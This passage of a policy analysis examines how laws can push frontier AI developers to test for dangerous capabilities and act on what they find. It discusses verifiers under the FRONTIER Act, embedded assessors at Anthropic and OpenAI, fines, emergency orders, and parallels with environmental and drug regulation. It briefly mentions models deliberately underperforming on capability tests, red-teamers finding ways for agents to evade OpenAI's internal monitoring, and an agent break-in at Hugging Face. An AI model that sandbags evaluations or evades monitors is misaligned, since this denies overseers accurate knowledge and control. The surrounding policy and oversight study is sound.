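The model is crude. It implies that a developer either tests fully or not at all. Real developers have other reasons to test, such as wanting to know what they are selling, and each further test usually finds less than the one before. The model also assumes that testing does not affect whether outsiders learn of a danger the developer leaves in place.

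Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, dropped that last assumption in a model of pollution. Investigating a problem produces documents that a court can demand and gives employees knowledge they can testify about, so a firm that investigates is more likely to get caught. Their example is the Coors Brewing Company, which learned from a costly review of its Colorado brewery that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state sought more than $1 million in fines based on Coors' own disclosure, without which it would never have known of the violations.

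An ordinary fine cannot solve this problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a leak does $10 million of harm. The regulator learns of it half the time if the firm has investigated and a quarter of the time if it has not. A $20 million fine gives a firm that has found the leak the right incentive to fix it, because the expected fine is $10 million, equal to the harm. But a firm that never looked expects to pay only $5 million. If the repair costs $6 million, that firm does better by staying ignorant, even though the repair would cost $4 million less than the harm it prevents.

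Pfaff and Sanchirico would charge more to firms that did not investigate. In the example, a $40 million fine for these firms makes ignorance cost $10 million as well. A firm that did investigate would pay the lower fine whether or not it disclosed or fixed what it found. Regulators rarely see how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose using signs that regulators can observe: how they discovered the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and what the firm did to correct it. An AI regulator might have better evidence of effort if the law requires developers to keep their test logs. Logs from tests of Larch record how many attempts the model had, with which tools and how much computing power.

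### Binding and record-only duties compared

For the public, the important figure is the share of dangerous models that end up with safeguards. It equals the proportion of crossings that testing finds, multiplied by the proportion of those that the developer then mitigates. A binding duty should raise the second proportion but may lower the first. The table again uses invented figures.

| Duty | Crossings found | Mitigated once found | Found and mitigated |
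|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Record-only | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Binding, with less testing | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Record-only, with more adoption | 80% | 60% | 48% |

In the first two rows, the binding duty protects more people even though testing under it is worse. But the record-only duty protects more if testing under the binding duty finds fewer than about 42% of crossings, or if developers under the record-only duty mitigate more than about 59% of what they find. Lawmakers also learn of about 80% of the crossings under the record-only duty, instead of 50%, which could be very valuable if they use the information to write better rules.

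Nobody has measured either percentage for frontier models under either kind of duty, or the chance that a missed crossing is later discovered. The share of crossings found is especially hard to measure because that requires knowing how many the tests missed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating these models as nascent. Some respondents to the *Expert Survey* worried that tests may find the abilities researchers already suspect but miss those nobody anticipated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on their long-term effectiveness is limited. Developers can estimate their own testing and mitigation costs, but they can only guess at the cost of being found out, which depends on courts and customers.

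The 80% for record-only duties may also be too high. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyses firms that can pay to learn how risky their products are. For any given amount of knowledge, compulsory disclosure is better for consumers, but firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary because they can withhold bad findings. So a duty to record Larch's dangers could discourage testing even if it required no safeguards, since customers and journalists would read the record.

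The exception is strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful. In Polinsky and Shavell's 2006 version of the analysis, firms under strict liability are indifferent about revealing risks, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. This result is less reassuring for AI than for products like lawnmowers, because a cyberattack with Larch could do more damage than Larch's developer could pay for, and the developer would have little reason to worry about losses beyond that point.

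### Prescribed tests and outside testers

The most direct way to stop a developer from testing too little is to prescribe the tests. American chemical regulation shows what can happen without such a rule. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. But *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the act did not require companies to test new chemicals before the EPA reviewed them unless the EPA had issued a rule requiring it, and that companies generally did not test voluntarily. For chemicals already on the market, the report found that the act generally left the EPA with the costly and slow work of obtaining data. Companies may have tested little to save money rather than to avoid bad news,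 but either way, the findings suggest that a duty to report known risks yields little information unless companies must also test for them.

Some companies also declared less than they knew. According to EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), enforcement cases had shown that some firms with evidence of serious health effects appeared to be evaluating it further and wrongly discounting it. The EPA responded by taking away that discretion. If an animal study found a statistically significant increase in tumours, for example, the company should consider reporting it immediately, without first weighing it against other evidence. A similar rule for Larch would make the developer report any successful attack on a hardened network, whether or not its staff thought the model had crossed a threshold.

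Prescribed tests set a minimum, but they go out of date and cover only the dangers someone anticipated. A developer can run a required test half-heartedly. Outside testers are meant to prevent that, but they have their own incentives, as an experiment in Gujarat, India, showed.

Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and the plants choose and pay the auditors. Some audits sold for as little as $200 to $300, less than taking the pollution readings would have cost. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the readings. In the second year they also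 linked the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on hiring more honest people. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

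This is the best evidence that a binding limit and honest measurement can coexist. A regulator could copy the arrangement for Larch by assigning the testers, paying them from a levy on developers and repeating some of their tests. Finding the testers would be harder. Karnofsky writes that reviewers need access to highly sensitive information, and that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best suited to the work. Paying testers centrally would remove one conflict of interest but would not increase the number of independent experts.

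### Safeguards that do not wait for a finding

A rule can also require safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Uncertainty then costs the developer money instead of saving it. With the earlier figures, a developer that did not test Larch would have to spend $100 million on mitigation. Full testing would cost $1 million and leave a one-in-five chance of spending the $100 million, for an expected total of $21 million. Testing would therefore save $79 million on average, even if nobody punished missed crossings.

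A bad test might save the developer even more money. Suppose it spends $500,000 on tests that find only half of all crossings, and the regulator accepts a negative result as ruling out the danger. The developer then has a 10% chance of paying for mitigation, and its expected cost falls to $10.5 million plus any penalty for a missed crossing. The penalty would again have to exceed $1.05 billion to make the thorough test worthwhile. A precautionary rule gives the developer a reason to test, but someone else has to decide how good a test must be before a negative result is accepted.

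Several developers have already voluntarily classified models this way, without waiting for proof that the risk was high. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, after work that included a well-resourced randomised controlled trial. A rule that required such proof would have left the model without those safeguards during those months. OpenAI took the same approach to the cyber abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex.

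These cases show that precautionary classification can work, but both companies chose it when the required safeguards were achievable. Anthropic felt pressure against it when the next threshold implied a pause. Anthropic's long uncertainty also shows how a precautionary rule can become permanent in practice. If no available test can rule out a danger, a developer pays for mitigation whatever its tests find, and no longer has a financial reason to test.

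A simpler approach is to require some safeguards for every frontier model. If $80 million of Larch's $100 million in mitigation were compulsory from the start, a finding would add only $20 million, and the penalty needed to make testing worthwhile would fall from $1.05 billion to $250 million. But developers would also spend $80 million on each of the four in five models that never cross the threshold. Baseline duties therefore make most sense for safeguards that are useful anyway, such as monitoring and protection of the weights, which also defend against ordinary crime. They are harder to justify for restrictions that turn away a large share of honest customers.

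### Protection for candid reports

Regulators can also reduce the penalty for coming forward. In 1991 chemical companies told the EPA that very high fines were discouraging them from searching their files for unreported risk studies. The EPA offered a program with penalties fixed in advance. A company that registered within three months and then audited its files would pay $15,000 for each late-reported study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. It would face no further civil penalty under the reporting rule for those studies. The EPA warned companies that did not join that it intended to actively pursue violations.

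EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* reports that the programme led to settlements with 123 companies by 1996. It also reports that many companies have responded to their own findings under the reporting rule by warning workers, changing labels or manufacturing methods, or stopping production. A duty to report can therefore lead to mitigation, though "many companies" does not show how often this happens. The 1991 offer concerned existing studies, so it made old findings cheaper to disclose but gave companies little reason to do new research.

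The EPA's permanent Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, covers environmental violations more generally. The agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and meets several other conditions. The company may still have to pay back what it gained by breaking the rules. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations under the policy. The EPA cited this as a success.

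*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared 137 cases that those organisations disclosed under the policy, covering about 3,400 violations, with cases from the EPA's standard enforcement between 1994 and 1999. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations but 17.0% of those the EPA found by its usual methods. The proposed fines, before any reduction, were also lower for the self-disclosed violations. In one group of 600 violations that the EPA publicised, 511 were a telephone company's failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

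Companies may have corrected their worst violations quietly, or never looked for them. The policy also excludes violations that caused or may cause serious harm, which explains some of the difference. Research on the policy is divided on whether closer enforcement encourages disclosure. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 violators that did not, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased its use. It also found that large companies were more likely to disclose, and again that they mostly disclosed reporting violations.

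For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour modelled on such policies, with reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. It would exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases. The environmental record suggests that a regulator might receive many reports of late paperwork and few of dangerous models. It could get more of the reports it needs if discovering a danger were never a violation in itself, however serious the danger. Finding that Larch can attack hardened networks should not count as a violation, but hiding that finding or releasing Larch without the required safeguards should. Immunity from fines would not reduce the cost of mitigation, though, which in the model is the main reason developers avoid testing for dangerous capabilities.

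### Scores before and after mitigation

A developer can also report a low score honestly if the law lets it test the model with safeguards on. Suppose that Larch succeeds in 60% of attacks on a test network without safeguards and 3% with them, and that a law requires further mitigation above 30%. If the law uses the score with safeguards, Larch is well below the threshold. The developer then has a good reason to build strong safeguards, and no longer has to worry that what the model can do without them will trigger the requirement.

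The 3% score leaves out an ability that the model would regain if a thief copied the weights or a customer found a jailbreak. Relying on the score also repeats the problem with mitigated findings under NEPA, because the developer could drop the safeguards once the low score had exempted it from further duties.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that even a model tested without safeguards can score too low, because it may deliberately underperform or later gain abilities from further training and new tools.

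OpenAI judged GPT-5.3-Codex's ability and safeguards separately, and a law could have developers do the same by requiring both scores. Larch's 60% would determine which safeguards it needs, and its 3% would help show whether they work. A regulator could also see from the wide gap between the scores how much depends on the safeguards working. But if the 60% triggers a duty, the developer again has a reason to test less rigorously, so the test without safeguards most needs a prescribed method and a tester the developer does not choose.

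## Auditors, penalties and powers to stop a model

An independent tester can measure what Larch can do, but somebody also has to check what the developer does about the results. This means checking whether the developer followed its own framework and whether that framework is good enough. A developer can do well on the first check and badly on the second, because it wrote the framework itself.

### Compliance and adequacy

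Suppose Larch's framework promises that staff will review every alert about suspicious use within 24 hours. To check compliance, an auditor needs the framework, the alert log and some staff to interview, but not access to the model. The auditor could draw 200 alerts at random, compare the time of each alert with the time of its review, and report that staff reviewed 197 of them on time.

To judge whether safeguards are adequate, an assessor has to find out whether the alerts go off when they should. The assessor sends disguised attacks through the monitoring system and finds out why it missed some of them. The assessor also tests Larch without its refusals to learn how much depends on the monitoring. Even then, the assessor must judge how much remaining risk is too much, because logs can't show that. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares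 the task to marking an essay. A glance shows whether the student answered the question, but most of the work is in judging the argument.

| Arrangement | What the outsider checks | Access the outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nothing compulsory; the framework must describe any use of outside assessors | Whatever the developer allows |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance, yearly from 2028 | What the audit needs, under rules in the act |
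| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance, yearly | Records, staff and systems, unredacted |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Compliance, and adequacy at least every six months | The same, with continuing monitoring |
| Assessors embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | Mostly adequacy, within an agreed scope | Similar to an employee's |
| White House accord | "Safety", so possibly either | Whatever the company agrees with its auditor |

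Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit. According to Mondaq, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report and give state officials a copy on request. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike accounting, frontier AI auditing does not yet have settled standards, so the first few audits may do much to define them.

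The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill of July 2026, would require both checks, but the adequacy assessment only for very large developers. King points out that a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold to count as very large, so a research venture that had spent well over $10 billion and sold nothing would escape the adequacy assessment. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

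### How the licensed verifiers would work

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an organisation that wants to judge adequacy must first get a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It submits a plan covering its tests and measures, its procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that the developer carries it out, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep its methods current. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. Read literally, the requirement for the plan is very hard to meet, because nobody yet has methods that can ensure acceptable mitigation.

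The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would have a year from the day a licensed verifier first had capacity. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the first compulsory assessment might not begin until the second half of 2028.

A verifier can see unredacted records and systems and talk to staff. The developer may impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in the report. The assessment covers internal use as well as release. Each report then starts a clock:

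| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The verifier sends its findings and any recommended corrective action to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously |
| 14 days later | The developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do |
| 7 days after that reply | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate |
| 30 days after the report | The developer sends the department a summary of the findings with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the report |

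The Under Secretary gets the report at the same time as the developer, which gives the developer less chance to negotiate away an unwelcome finding. Officials who think the redactions in a published copy are excessive can ask the Under Secretary to review them.

A frontier model can change a lot in six months, so the bill also provides for reports between the regular ones. If the verifier concluded that a new ability had made an earlier favourable finding about Larch invalid, it would have to report this within seven days. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or to reproduce a finding. If the verifier concluded that Larch posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

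The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was materially misleading, it departs significantly from the plan, it loses its independence, or technology makes its methods obsolete. A verifier also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the developer alone was at fault. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence, so the main penalty for carelessness is losing the licence.

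### Whether the developer must make the correction

As introduced, the bill does not clearly require the developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations. Section 5 requires the developer only to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The section's list of punishable violations includes failing to hire a verifier, grant access, or answer and publish reports, but not failing to make the recommended corrections. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to check whether the developer acted, but that assessment produces only another report.

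Supporters of the bill have also treated this as a gap. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for government tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two sponsors, outlined a revised version. It would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This addition suggests that section 5 does not already give them that power.

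The revision would change the outcome for Larch. If a verifier recommended identity checks and the developer refused, an official could order them, and the developer could no longer avoid them by amending its framework. Trahan had not published the full text by late November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. That may help her version, but President Trump could still veto it.

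### Competition among verifiers

The bill's supporters argue that technical rules go out of date quickly. King argues that the bill would attract AI company engineers, insurance veterans and staff from the world's AI safety institutes to verification work, and that they could update their methods without a new law. The idea dates from at least April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which government sets the goal and licensed private regulators compete to achieve it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a statement that Lori Trahan's office included in *What They're Saying*, although he still wanted some flaws fixed.

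Verifiers may compete on leniency, because each developer chooses its own. King writes that no developer will want a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably true, but a developer may also not want one known to be strict. When the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors, many audits were false.

As an invented example, suppose a verifier earns $20 million from Larch's developer and thinks a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing the contract. The expected cost of a harsh report is then $6 million. A soft report puts a $100 million licence at risk, but only if someone discovers that the verifier was too soft. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the expected cost of a soft report is $2 million. The harsh report is cheaper only if that chance exceeds 6%.

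Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could work for years before a disaster exposed it. The Under Secretary's power to have findings reproduced could raise the odds of discovery well above 6%, especially if officials used it on a random sample, but the bill lets them decide how often to use it. For the yearly compliance audits, the bill bans fees that depend on the result, but it leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the department. The researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors and paid them from a common fund, but the bill does not have officials do either for verifiers.

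A verifier also depends on employees to tell it where to look. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticises the bill for dropping the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. Staff could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but the bill itself would not stop their employer from firing them for it. Illinois's law prohibits such retaliation.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

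Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside assessors voluntarily. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. Earlier outside evaluators mostly tested the model through an external interface, which reveals little about how the developer uses the model internally.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that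 they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The arrangements became more permanent in the autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. New models arrive every few months, so a long delay could damage a report as much as a redaction. Assessors who hope to be invited back may find it hard to refuse a request for delay.

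Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change. METR can only recommend and publish, and no law prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

Recommendations can still have an effect. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported that researchers from METR and Redwood had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as Astra. The assessors can take only part of the credit, because OpenAI had its own strong reasons to do this after the summer. The fix also served OpenAI's interests, since it does not want its agents breaking into other companies.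 Nobody has yet seen what happens when embedded assessors recommend a safeguard that would drive away a large share of a developer's customers.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors work continuously rather than make short visits, cover at least monitoring, security controls and model alignment, and publish a detailed report every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because it disliked them, and the assessors would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to government if other channels failed.

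They also propose that the developer publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and its plan for adopting them, then report its progress. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar reply within 14 days, but with less of the detail made public. The developer could still decline a recommendation, but its reply would at least turn general wording into a specific promise. "We will add identity checks by 1 March" is much easier to check than "appropriate access controls", and if the developer wrote the date into its framework, the state laws would make it binding.

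Developers may hesitate because assessors could see trade secrets, take up staff time, or find violations that expose the developer to fines, as Coors' review of its brewery did. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, staff vetting and terms agreed in advance, including rules for documents that a court orders the developer to produce.

### The White House accord

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

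The companies have since accepted a 31 December deadline for forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts on time will therefore begin before those standards are due, and may have little to use at first except the company's own documents.

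A company that missed the deadline would break a public promise to the president, which could hurt a business that depends on government goodwill. But the accord is voluntary, so the promise is not a binding commitment in the sense used here. Hiring an auditor also does not commit a company to fix what the auditor finds.

### What a breach costs

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that Illinois allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a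 first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The FRONTIER Act would keep the $1 million figure but count each day as a separate violation. In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

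Suppose Larch's developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue, spent $500 million on computing power to train Larch, and breaks one duty for 100 days:

| Law or proposal | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.01% |
| Illinois SB 315, one later violation | $3 million | 0.03% |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duty | $100 million | 1% |
| SB 1047, later violation | $150 million | 1.5% |
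| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $1 billion | 10% |

The developer earns $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, in less than an hour. If identity checks cost it $20 million a year, omitting them for 100 days saves about $5.5 million, so a single fine would be cheaper than compliance even if the state were certain to impose it. California could argue that each day was a separate violation, which would raise the maximum to $100 million, but SB 53, unlike the federal bill, does not state this explicitly. At $100 million, the checks would be cheaper once the chance of paying the full fine exceeded 5.5%.

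Bad publicity may cost a developer more than any of the smaller fines. Fines of any size apply only to breaches of the duty as written, so a developer that removed identity checks from its framework before removing them from the product would owe no fine under the state laws.

### California's suit against OpenAI

General law can reach further. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

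Foreseeability is central to negligence law, and the allegation concerns the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, which SB 53 gives the state little power to challenge directly. If a court accepts the allegation, a developer could follow its framework fully and still be liable because the framework was too weak. That would give every developer a reason to strengthen its framework and to listen to assessors who point out weaknesses, since a warning on file makes it easier to show that the harm was foreseeable. It could also make some developers reluctant to invite assessors.

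The FRONTIER Act would still let states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so lawsuits based on those laws could probably continue. Such lawsuits are slow, and this one began about four months after the break-in. Nobody died in the break-in, but after a much larger attack, a court could compensate the victims only to the extent that the developer could pay.

### Orders to restrict or stop a model

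The FRONTIER Act's strongest tool is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, normally once the developer had been given a chance to respond and fix the problem. That order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

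An order could suspend Larch entirely, suspend only its attack abilities, or apply only to customers whose identity the developer had not checked. By default, it would also cover modified versions of Larch and later models trained largely on Larch's outputs, so the developer could not escape the order by renaming a slightly different model. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

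How often the Secretary could use this power depends on how courts interpret the word "present". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, any serious risk that exists today is "present", even if no attack is under way. A developer would argue that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court might well agree. If it did, a verifier could keep judging Larch's safeguards inadequate for a year without giving the Secretary grounds to act.

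Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that sets a higher barrier to blocking a model. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

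The main difference is timing. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer can then get a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, but courts can hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge first, and Larch could stay on sale in the meantime. The draft gives better protection against an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons, though it protects less well when the evidence of danger is strong but incomplete, as evidence about frontier models has usually been.

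Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that occurred days before the bill was introduced.

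### Why a power to stop release is stronger than a fine

A developer that pays a fine still keeps the rest of what it gained from the breach. Suppose the model Larch would earn $10 million a day, and protecting its weights properly would delay its release by 60 days. Waiting would cost the developer $600 million in lost sales. If it released Larch at once and was fined $1 million a day for breaking its framework, it would pay at most $60 million over the same period. The developer would be $540 million better off even if the government caught it on the first day and fined it every day after that.

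If Larch cannot go on sale until the protection is in place, the developer earns nothing by skipping it. Each day of delay costs the developer $10 million, which gives it a strong incentive to finish the work. The regulator does not have to guess how large a fine would deter the developer or prove a breach afterwards. The developer holds most of the evidence, and a permission requirement makes it produce that evidence before it can sell Larch.

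Timing matters even more when the harm is irreversible. If Larch's developer published the weights without adequate safeguards, a court could fine it heavily, but the copies would remain in circulation. An emergency order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly acting with it, but would not in practice stop an anonymous attacker abroad, so officials would have to act before the weights were published.

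A requirement to get permission before release is considerably stronger than an emergency power to stop a model, because if officials do nothing, the model stays off the market instead of remaining on sale. Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act as introduced would require such permission.

Stopping a model also does harm. Defenders lose a useful tool, and customers may move to competitors with weaker safeguards. Officials may hesitate to use the power at all, because these losses are immediate and visible, whereas the attack that an order prevents never happens. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by allowing partial orders and requiring each one to state the criteria for lifting it. An order that suspended Larch's attack abilities until identity checks were running would leave most customers unaffected, and the developer would know what it had to do.

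## Whether attached conditions are kept

A regulator that lets Larch go on sale with conditions attached must still check whether the developer keeps them. Few AI conditions have been binding long enough to establish a record of compliance. But drug regulators and environment departments have attached conditions to approvals for decades, and auditors and researchers have counted how many the companies kept.

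### Drugs sold before the final trial

A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, a small group takes the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose. Phase 2 gives a first idea of whether the drug works. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Phase 3 trials enrol about 630 patients on average and last 38 months, according to *From Signal to Certainty*, a paper on trials for lung disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

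People dying of AIDS could not wait for the standard approval process, and in 1992 the FDA created a faster route called accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. The company has to show an effect on an early measurement, such as the size of a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It can then sell the drug on condition that it runs a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit. The FDA grants full approval if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

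*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. But until a drug's confirmatory trial is finished, patients take it without knowing whether it will help them.

Drug companies often finish confirmatory trials late. The FDA's main drug centre granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a review by the US health department's inspector general, found that 104 of these approvals still had unfinished trials in May 2022, and that 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials five to twelve years late. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion in four years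 on the drugs with overdue trials.

The figure of 35 in 104 understates how often companies were late, because it includes trials that were not yet due and leaves out trials that companies had finished late. A fairer measure counts only trials that companies had completed or should have completed. By that measure, 54 of 100 were late, according to *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, which covers approvals from 2012 to mid-2021. For blood diseases, 13 of 14 were late.

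Official records of whether confirmatory trials are on time can also mislead, because deadlines can be revised. At the end of 2021, 30 approvals had been waiting for confirmation longer than the usual 3.2 years. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* counts 22 of them as on time, but 12 of those met only revised deadlines. A generous first deadline can mislead in the same way. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* notes that when the FDA approved aducanumab, a disputed Alzheimer's drug, in 2021, it gave the maker nine years to complete the confirmatory trial.

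Companies had fulfilled 69 of 86 trial requirements (80%) for non-cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 1992 to 2018, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*. But nine of the trials, covering eight approved uses, failed to confirm that the drug worked. Only one of the eight uses, for an antibiotic, lost its approval because of the failure, and that took more than eleven years. Three others gained full approval after different trials succeeded.

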